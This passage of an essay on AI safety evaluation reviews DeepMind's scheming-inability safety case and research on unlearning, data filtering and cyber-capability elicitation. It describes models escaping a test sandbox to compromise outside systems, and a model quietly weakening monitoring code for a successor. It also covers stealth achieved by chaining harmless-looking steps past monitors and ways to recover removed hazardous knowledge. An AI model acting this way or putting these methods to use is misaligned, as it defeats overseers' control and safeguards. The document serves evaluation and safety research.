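The first premise is plausible because scheming is covert by definition. A model that is bad at hiding its actions will not succeed at it for long, and a model that doesn't know how people are monitoring it will struggle to avoid detection. Google DeepMind expects sabotage of code, research and decisions to be important threats, and all three are less dangerous if a colleague notices early. DeepMind bases its estimate of how much stealth a model would need on experience with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

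DeepMind also identified several reasons its argument might fail. For example, an AI system may act faster than its overseers can follow, and developers may oversee it less closely than they would a person. DeepMind published its tests so that others could run them. Google describes the approach as exploratory and uses it alongside tests of whether a model can automate AI research. It considers those tests a more mature way of managing the same risk.

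### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that treats a case as finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then built its own model of the system, worked out its own paths to harm, checked every step of the argument for defeaters (reasons it might fail), and wrote counter-cases against the parts the conclusion depended on most. DeepMind had little involvement. It clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

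The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth and found two clear ones. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In Knight Capital's 2012 trading accident, one bad change also got past the usual checks.

How much these cases prove depends on what "severe" means. The safety case does not define it, so the reviewers use their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The CrowdStrike incident meets that definition. Knight Capital lost just over $460 million, so by the reviewers' standard it shows how ordinary controls fail but is not an example of severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and it is doubtful that even CrowdStrike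 fits that description. If a loss above $1 billion counts as severe, CrowdStrike refutes DeepMind's supporting claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both cases are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because they were accidents.

The text of the safety case mostly argues for that narrower claim. The broader claim at the top of its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional and rested on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm in any case. The broad claim must also cover accidents and three scenarios that the reviewers constructed, in which an employee gives a coding or security agent too much access. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful in these scenarios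 but not necessary in any of them. The scenarios came from discussion, and nobody has tested them.

A more damaging objection is that a deployment can supply the abilities that the model lacks. The model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions, its stored notes or an employee's message contain that information. The reviewers argue that the surrounding software can also partly supply stealth, by chaining steps that each look harmless to a monitor. This is the dictionary problem from the translation example. Perhaps every route to harm by scheming requires the *system* to have the facts about its deployment. The tests measure whether the *model* can find and use those facts itself, which is only one way to meet that requirement. If someone gives the model the facts, $A$ in the formula is no longer a necessary condition, and a model can fail all 11 awareness tests while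 the route stays open.

DeepMind could answer this objection by specifying the system, but the reviewers found that it had not. Even "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore drew up a model of a realistic deployment, with eleven components in four layers: the people who set and review tasks; the software that assembles prompts and keeps memory; the language model; and the tools, permissions, monitors and logs. By their account, DeepMind tested one of the eleven components. That may be slightly harsh, since Google reports that it tested at least Gemini 3 Pro with scaffolding for step-by-step reasoning and reflection. But such scaffolding is still very different from months of memory accumulated inside a company.

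Leaving the system undefined also confuses the type of argument. An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever the surroundings, as with the infant who can't take the diamond. But DeepMind sets the required level of stealth so high because human oversight would catch anything less. If that oversight lapses, a less stealthy model might succeed without having become any more capable. The case therefore depends on a control argument, but it gives no operational details of the oversight and no evidence of how well it works.

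On the second premise, the reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the specific behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. Nine of the 11 awareness tests require the agent to realise that it must edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count the 11 as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools or gives up early.

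The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities instead of at least one. If the first premise is true, and severe harm requires both, ruling out one is enough. Ruling out both is still a sensible precaution, because if stealth alone turned out to be enough for severe harm, an argument based only on poor situational awareness would fail, but one that ruled out both abilities could still hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's moderate stealth results suggest that the stronger argument would have been hard to make.

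Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appeared ten days before the review, still combines the two abilities in a single level that triggers further risk assessments, so a model with excellent situational awareness and poor stealth stays below it. The framework defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds easier to meet than the safety case's standard of the most skilled humans. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a later model, reports that Google saw gains in its misalignment tests but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the level. Inconsistent success at a necessary step means that $P(s)$ is low but not zero, so the step is still open. For stealth, how reassuring a low $P(s)$ is depends on whether someone would notice the failed attempts, since a model that can try repeatedly without being caught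 needs only one success.

### Checking whether a step is really shared

The weaknesses in DeepMind's argument suggest a series of checks for any claim that all routes pass through a particular step. Their order matters somewhat, because the later checks are meaningless if the step is badly described.

1. Describe the step by its result and leave out who does it. For Kalamang, the step is having the meanings of the words, and remembering them is one branch of it.

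2. Go through the map route by route and try to complete each without the step. For every route, ask whether a document, a tool, another model, a person or the deployment itself could supply the result, and whether the actor in the claim might have it already. One workable substitute is enough to turn the step into an OR junction, and each branch then needs its own tests.

3. Search for past cases in which the outcome occurred without the step. Fix the definition of the outcome first. Otherwise the two sides will argue over whether a case like Knight Capital was severe enough, as they would have to here.

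4. Supply the result and run the tests again. For DeepMind's case, this would mean giving the model an accurate description of its deployment and seeing whether it does better at the stealth tests and at complete sabotage exercises in a sealed environment. If it does, poor situational awareness was holding it back and a helpful prompt can remove the obstacle. If it does no better, something else is stopping it, and the developer has learned which step to examine next.

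5. Block the result and ask a separate team to complete a harmless version of the task anyway, by any means that the claim allows. In the translation example, the team would have to produce good translations with the model's writing disabled. It would probably do so within the hour by asking a speaker of the language to write them, if the claim allows such help.

6. Test whether the step is really blocked, under the conditions most favourable to success.

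A step that passes the first five checks is probably shared by every route on the map. The fifth check also offers some protection against routes missing from the map, since the team is free to invent one. That protection is limited by the team's time and imagination, and by how closely the harmless task resembles the real one.

### Looking for routes missing from the map

Google defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs for severe harm on the "main foreseeable paths". It accepts the risk of a model below all these levels because such a model should lack the capabilities required to contribute substantially to the harm. This conclusion covers every path, although the definition covers only the main foreseeable ones. It follows only if the paths that Google missed require capabilities at least as great as those on the paths it found. That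 may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

Testers miss routes even in small environments that they built or commissioned themselves. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 hard cybersecurity challenges it solved. Google's experts judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and counted them as solved. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

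Which routes appear on the map depends on the sources used to make it. For its cyber risk model, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked one or two experts per attack what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. This works well for finding the steps that have mattered for human attackers, but it will tend to miss routes they avoided because the work was too tedious. AI may make those routes easy.

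An independent team can find some of the routes the developer missed if it draws its own map before seeing the developer's. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that team members work individually before comparing results, because people who start from somebody else's list tend to stay close to it. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural wish to confirm that it is safe. In the first reading, those who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety assurance found more of the problems. For a hazardous task, the team should probably also include people who do the legitimate version of the work, since they know which official steps everyone skips.

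The reviewers' map included a type of path that a test of one model at one time would miss. A model that helps write its developer's monitoring and evaluation software could weaken it slightly, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later, so neither model would complete the route alone. The reviewers rate the plausibility of such paths as low to moderate but rising. They also describe a version without scheming, in which employees gradually hand over so much work that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to oversee. One round of review took about four person-months. Part of that time went into reconstructing information that DeepMind could have supplied, such as a description of the system, so a developer who wants a better map for the same effort should first provide that information.

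Comparing two independent maps also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that the developer lists 12 routes, the outside team lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The outside team found half of the developer's routes, so if it also found half of all the routes there are, the total is

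$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two lists together contain 16 routes, which leaves about four that neither team found. The estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that all routes are equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and think of the same obvious routes first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one route. A small overlap therefore shows that the map is unfinished, but a large overlap doesn't show that it is complete, because the teams may just have had the same training.

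Whatever the search turns up, the map should include a branch for routes that nobody has listed, with an explicit probability $u$ that one of them works. The limit for alternatives then becomes

$$P(\text{task}) \le \sum_i P(r_i) + u$$

If a claim allows a 10% chance of success and the listed routes add up to 4%, the developer has to argue that $u$ is at most 6%. A well-supported shared step makes that easier, because only the unlisted routes that avoid the step still count towards $u$. Leaving the branch out sets $u$ to zero, which would be hard to defend for a task people have only recently begun to attempt with AI.

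## Testing whether removed knowledge can be looked up

A model can recall knowledge or look it up, so a model that has lost one ability may still have the other. Researchers can test this by training a model without some body of knowledge and then giving it that knowledge as text. They compare a *closed-book* test, in which the model answers from memory, with an *open-book* test, in which the same questions come with a passage containing the answer.

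In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment of this sort, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They fairly thoroughly prevented the model from answering from memory, but it could still answer when given the relevant information in its prompt. They then blocked that route too, but a combination of the two routes still worked.

### Models that never read the material

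O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training text. One model's text was left unfiltered. For the others, a filter first removed documents on hazardous areas of biology. It flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strong version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In the last phase of training, a weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

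The closed-book questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany hazardous knowledge. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above the models with the best existing safeguards. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

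A bad score like this could also come from a model that knows the answers but doesn't give them. Filtering makes that less likely, because the missing training data would explain the score, but filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from stray French phrases in its English training documents.

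Further training on unrelated text is a better check. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A model can't learn much about biological threats from general text, so if its score rises anyway, it probably had the knowledge already. The filtered models' scores did not change. For comparison, the team gave an unfiltered model *circuit-breaking*, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on a forbidden topic. This model had also done badly on the closed-book questions, but training on WikiText quickly undid the protection. It had therefore known the answers without being able to produce them, whereas the filtered models, with similarly poor scores, didn't know them.

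Someone who wanted to restore the knowledge would train the model on biology instead. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once) on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Several hundred steps are usually enough for an attacker to undo safeguards that were added after training. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with such safeguards.

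It is less clear how much protection this gives. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the training needed to recover the lost performance. Both descriptions can be true if the score climbed slowly. Either way, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs only about $50 in rented hardware. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable training text. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly hazardous text would presumably be harder to assemble. The 10,000 steps are therefore good evidence that the filtered models didn't know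 the material, but they are a weak barrier against someone who already has the text.

For specialised biological models, the removed data is often already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from sentences, with and without the proteins of viruses. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about them. Further training on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost under $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that people might recover filtered capabilities from such models by fine-tuning them or by reading the capabilities out of their internal representations.

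### Supplying the text

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. An expert was supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert would find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed what they remembered about the subject but left their ability to read about it. The models with circuit-breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. This makes sense because circuit-breaking disrupts how the model processes the topic, largely regardless of whether the text comes from memory or from the prompt.

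The two safeguards therefore seem to complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models with both, then combined the attacks by training the models further and supplying the abstract. The results form a two-by-two table.

| | No text supplied | Text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | Filtering, circuit-breaking and the two together all hold | Filtering fails; circuit-breaking holds, with or without filtering |
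| **Further training** | Circuit-breaking fails; filtering holds much longer, with or without circuit-breaking | Everything fails |

For the model with both safeguards, three of the four cells look reassuring. An evaluator who tested retrieval and further training separately would have ruled out both routes and wrongly concluded that the model could not answer the questions.

The likely explanation is that each attack removes a different obstacle. Training undoes the circuit-breaking, so the model can read the abstract normally and get the missing biology from it instead of having to learn it from the training. If so, the combined attack may need far fewer than 10,000 steps, since even training on Wikipedia articles weakened circuit-breaking in the closed-book test.

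Statisticians call this an interaction. Let $S_{tx}$ be the model's score, where $t$ is 1 if it received further training and $x$ is 1 if it received the text. The interaction is

$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 25% with neither aid, which is chance on four-option questions, and 30% with either one alone. If the gains added up, it would score 35% with both. If it instead scores 85%, the interaction is 50 percentage points, which we could not have predicted from the other three scores.

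An evaluator with little time should start with the combined cell. If the model fails there, it would probably fail in the other three cells too, provided that the further training did not damage its reading comprehension. A few open-book questions on a harmless subject would check that. If the model succeeds in the combined cell, the claim that the capability is absent is false, and the single tests are useful mainly for finding out which safeguard failed. The unfiltered model should take the same tests, because if it also fails with the text supplied, the questions are too hard to test the filter.

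### Whether forgetting can reach the prompt

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect *unlearning* leaves a model able to do a forbidden task once someone supplies the missing knowledge. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They reasoned that no unlearning method can remove knowledge more completely than never training on it, and that a model can still learn from its prompt something it never trained on.

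Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that must not reason about tigers. The developer removes the concept perfectly, but the model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers again. The developer can't remove those simpler concepts too, because the model needs "striped" to reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model. They argued from examples and ran no experiment. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to perfect removal, and those models did use the supplied text.

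The argument is weaker for the unlearning methods that developers use, because these often remove more than the knowledge. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) taught facts about fictional authors to two models, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then applied six unlearning methods and asked the models about the authors with the facts in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the facts. In the smaller model, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100% of its original level. Some outputs were gibberish, including one that repeated a single syllable.

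Peng and colleagues treat this damage to reading as a defect, since people may legitimately want a model to discuss a document they have given it. To repair it, they added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards the model for answering from supplied text as the original model would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average open-book score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 in the smaller model and from 0.62 to 0.97 in the larger one, while closed-book scores moved by only two or three percentage points. The damage to reading could therefore be repaired without undoing the forgetting. A developer whose safety argument counts that damage as a second closed route could lose that protection in the next update, when a colleague fixes the damage as a bug.

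In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put two models of 6 and 7 billion parameters through repeated rounds of unlearning until performance collapsed. Giving the models five worked examples from the forgotten data did not restore performance, nor did jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) or compressing the weights. A short period of further training did restore it in many of the unlearned models. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the forgetting was permanent.

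This is weaker evidence against the retrieval route than it may appear, because the collapsed models had also become much worse at material they were supposed to keep, and a model that does badly at everything will do badly with examples too. Five examples are also a different kind of help from a passage that contains the answer. Still, the result shows that neither supplying information nor retraining can replace the other as a test. Supplied text worked at once for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, while retraining was slow. For the collapsed models, examples failed but retraining was quick.

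Even the closed-book test needs more than one form of question. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions about a forgotten fact with questions that reach it through an intermediate fact. After unlearning, answers were often easier to recover with the indirect questions. So a low score on direct questions may mean only that the developer has blocked the obvious way of asking.

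### When the model has to search for itself

In all these open-book tests, the researchers put the answer in the prompt. A model with a search tool first has to recognise that it needs help, write a query and pick out the right result. If it failed at any of these steps, it would not get the answer.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, unlearn facts about public figures or the Harry Potter books, then tested them with and without live web search and local databases. The score for public figures is the share of the reference answer that appears, in the right order, in the model's reply. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a common unlearning method called negative preference optimisation cut this score from 58.2 to 28.3 when the model worked from memory. With tools, the original model scored 86.7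 and the unlearned one 86.0, so unlearning made almost no difference.

The 4-billion-parameter model recovered less completely. On the Harry Potter questions, its score fell from 37.9 to 9.7 after unlearning and rose to 29.8 with tools, compared with 43.3 for the original model with the same tools. The models generally used their tools more on the subjects targeted for unlearning after unlearning than before.

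This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that the same method impaired the use of supplied text, but the two teams used different facts and training settings, and Chen and colleagues' unlearning left much of the knowledge in place. Gentle unlearning may preserve a model's ability to use supplied text, while harsher unlearning damages it. If so, evaluators can infer little from the method's name about whether a model can still use text it looks up, and they have to test the particular model.

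Chen and colleagues also tried to close the search route by training the unlearned models further in simulated environments, with penalties for searching for the forgotten facts or revealing them. The 8-billion-parameter model's score with tools dropped from 86.0 to 33.8, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept most of the benefit with different search tools. But this training teaches the model not to search for the facts or not to reveal them, which is non-compliance rather than inability. Anyone claiming absence on the basis of this training would also have to show that its effects survive further training, which the effects of circuit-breaking did not.

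The search was also easier than it would be for most hazardous tasks. Famous people and a best-selling series of novels are among the easiest subjects to look up, and one of the local databases contained passages from the books. These results show that small models can find forgotten facts that are readily available. They may be much less able to find facts that are obscure or scattered.

A developer that runs the search system can also remove the documents from it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that copies can remain in search indexes, caches, logs and summaries after a file is deleted. It recommends testing the whole system with retrieval on and off, and again after rebuilding the index. Even after these steps, a user can still paste the text into the prompt.

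### Does looking things up add anything?

If a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point and conclude that the model would probably offer limited uplift in such cases. Their open-book test supports this conclusion, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract could easily answer them without the model.

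The objection applies only to claims about uplift. It is often right about those, but it holds only if getting the documents is most of the work. Anybody can in principle read the grammar and dictionary of Kalamang, the Papuan language in the earlier example. Most people would still need a long time with both books before they could translate a page, while a model with the same books in its prompt produces a draft almost immediately. The documents are equally available to both, so the uplift comes from what the model does with them.

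This kind of synthesis matters when no single document states the answer, or when the user can't understand the documents or apply them to their own problem. In the tiger example, too, the model has to assemble the concept from parts that are harmless on their own. Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers can't easily foresee what a model will be able to infer from a set of harmless facts.

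A test for synthesis would spread the necessary facts over several passages, none of which contains the answer. People with and without the model would get the same passages and the same amount of time. If those with the model do no better, the retrieval route is open but adds little. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions don't test synthesis, because each can be answered from one abstract.

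Filtering may also hinder synthesis more than simple lookup. Someone who has never studied biology can find a stated fact in an abstract, but will struggle to reconcile five papers that each assume the basics. A filtered model may have the same difficulty, because the filter removed much of the background along with the hazardous details. The open-book results would then understate how well filtering works, and the same test would show this.

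### Larger models

The language models in the open-book and search experiments had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to follow instructions or to compete with the best models of their size. Today's leading models are far more capable, and greater size could change the results in either direction.

Filtering seems to limit recall more effectively as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. The gap was smaller in smaller models. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models, where retraining also took more resources as size increased. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access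 Control* (2026) reports the trend for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. It also describes placing sensitive knowledge in removable modules, and removing a module has nearly the same effect as filtering.

Larger models are probably better at retrieval because they read and search better. In Chen and colleagues' tests on public figures, tools raised the unlearned model's score by 24.0 points at 4 billion parameters and by 57.7 points at 8 billion. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and part of the difference arises because the larger one had forgotten more. But if both tendencies continue, larger models will look safer on closed-book tests while becoming better able to look up what was removed.

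### Which routes each method closed

The table gives the results by method. "Partly" means performance fell but remained well above the floor, and a dash means there is no result.

| Method | Tested by | Memory route | Supplied text or search | Further training | Text and training together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, language models | O'Brien and colleagues | Closed | Open | Slow to reopen, but cheap with the right data | Open |
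| Circuit-breaking | O'Brien and colleagues | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Filtering with circuit-breaking | O'Brien and colleagues | Closed | Closed | Slow to reopen | Open |
| Filtering, protein models | Maiwald and colleagues | Partly closed | – | Open for under $80 | – |
| Negative preference optimisation | Chen and colleagues | Partly closed | Open | – | – |
| The same, with training against searching | Chen and colleagues | – | Partly closed | – | – |
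| Six unlearning methods | Peng and colleagues | Closed to varying degrees | Partly or fully closed | – | – |
| Unlearning with a term that protects reading | Peng and colleagues | Closed to varying degrees | Open | – | – |
| A single round of unlearning | Xu and colleagues | Partly closed | – | Open | – |

How much the last two columns matter depends on who can change the weights. If the developer has published them, anyone can retrain the model, and none of these methods supports a claim that the capability is absent. If the developer keeps them secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, only the memory and supplied-text columns apply. Filtering with circuit-breaking closed both of those routes in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, so it is the best candidate here for supporting a claim that a hosted model lacks the capability. That claim would still cover only short factual questions,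 and it would no longer hold if someone stole the weights.

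## Testing with tools, longer runs and further training

Giving a model a passage that contains the answer is an easy test to run. A determined user could also give it a debugger, let it work for days or retrain it. An evaluator who claims the model would still fail has to try these routes too. The evaluator could always try another tool or run the model for another day, and so also needs a defensible point at which to stop.

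### The same model with better tools

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, includes small programs with memory errors. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit the error or crash the program. It could not run anything or write out its reasoning. Models scored badly, and Meta concluded that, in their current state, they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered this format unrealistically difficult, because human researchers make a guess, test it and correct it. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length over up to 16 steps, gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and checked its solutions automatically.

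On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 with Naptime. Part of that rise came from extra attempts, since Meta's figure is for one attempt and the 1.00 took ten. With one attempt each, Glazunov and Brand measured 0.02 with Meta's prompt and 0.71 with Naptime. With twenty attempts each, the scores were 0.20 and 1.00. On a second group, with more advanced memory errors, some problems had an easy unintended solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts from 0.32 to 0.55, a much smaller gain than on the first group.

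The corrected tests also show why an evaluator should combine tools with repeated attempts. These are the scores of another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, with better crash detection | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Naptime's tools | 0.22 | 0.58 |

An evaluator who tried the tools once would have concluded that they made the model worse, and one who only repeated the original test would have seen a gain of 0.05. Making both changes raised the score by 0.31. The interaction, calculated as for O'Brien and colleagues' combined attack, is $0.58-0.22-0.32+0.27=0.31$. It equals the entire gain because the separate effects, $-0.05$ and $+0.05$, cancel out. A plausible explanation is that a complicated set of tools gives the model more ways to go wrong in any single run, but a run that goes well gets further.

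The wording of the prompt also affected the results. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 on the first group of tests with tools and twenty attempts, using a prompt that did not say the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the score rose to 0.72.

More attempts with the original prompt would not have revealed any of this. Every solution the models found with it earned only partial credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off around 0.50 however often the models tried. A plot of GPT-4 Turbo's score against the number of attempts would have shown an apparent ceiling at half marks, even though the model could get full marks with a debugger.

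Tools don't help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without them and 0.21 with them over twenty attempts, and Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls together. A developer therefore can't assume that tools which did nothing for last year's model will do nothing for its successor. (None of these models was close to replacing a security researcher. The tests always contained a bug, and finding the right place to look is a large part of the real job.)

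### Longer runs

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep test runs short, because models tended to lose track of the task and extra time was mostly wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with the AI security company Irregular, says this has changed for cybersecurity. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

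A fixed token budget is most misleading for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These figures are rough, since AISI also describes the relationship as at most proportional, which would allow no more than a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks tend to be long. The simulated 32-step network attack takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

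The token budget can also change a developer's overall assessment of a model's capabilities. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, AISI estimates this at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on six tasks in AISI's suite that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI keeps the cap for this measurement so that it can compare models over time, but warns that it understates what they can do. An evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent therefore can't reuse the capped scores.

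More computing helps on only some tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens. Performance on cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, difficult academic questions and command-line work kept improving well past the usual budgets, but every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak.

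That makes feedback part of the test design. McFadyen and colleagues ran their five non-cyber benchmarks in two ways. In one, they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other, they told it only that they had saved the answer. Feedback mattered most on the academic questions and on one of the software benchmarks. Whether a hazard evaluation should give feedback depends on how much the actor would get in practice. Somebody attacking a computer usually learns quickly whether the attack worked, so a test without feedback would be too hard. A beginner in a laboratory may not learn for weeks whether an experiment worked, and may misread the result.

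A curve may flatten because of limits in the test. McFadyen and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts and poor management of the model's working context as possible causes. They deliberately used simple techniques and present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

Where a run fails is also informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise and the test gave little evidence about the rest. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between.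 The claim "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete this attack" would have been false within about a month unless it specified the version.

### Agents that stop early

A large budget doesn't help if the agent stops before using it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two models with published weights up to 2,000 turns per run to exploit already patched flaws in a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs a web page's code. Under the benchmark's normal rule, a run ends as soon as the model replies without using a tool, typically to report that it has finished or can get no further. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended 96.7% of its runs this way with budget left over, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro ended 92.7%.

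The benchmark covers 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code up to running any code the attacker chooses. Kang and colleagues' coverage score is the share of these abilities that a model achieved in at least one of three runs, averaged over tasks. They compared the normal rule with two alternatives on 21 of the benchmark's 41 tasks.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
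| Model told to continue, with summaries of earlier work | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| The same, with better handling of its notes | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Nobody retrained either model. The results for the most dangerous ability, running arbitrary code, are more worrying than the averages. Under the normal stopping rule, neither model managed to do it. With continued running and better notes, DeepSeek's model did so on 9.5% of the tasks and MiMo on 23.8%. An evaluator who accepted the original stopping point would have reported zero for this ability. The longer runs were cheap, averaging $2.82 for DeepSeek's model and $14.56 for MiMo.

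The 21 tasks were favourable because Claude Mythos Preview had already achieved arbitrary code execution on each. Across all 41 tasks, the coverage of DeepSeek's model still nearly doubled, from 22.7% to 44.5%. The results cover only two models and one piece of software, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The models' notes sometimes stated that a particular ability was impossible to achieve, but the same run later achieved it in 10.6% of these cases for DeepSeek's model and 13.7% for MiMo. Runs without such a statement achieved the ability about twice as often (21.8% and 28.7%), so the statements were somewhat informative. Part of the difference could arise because runs without a statement had all 2,000 turns in which to succeed, while the others had only the turns left after it. Evaluators shouldn't count a model's report that something can't be done as a test result, but at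 most use it to decide where to look next.

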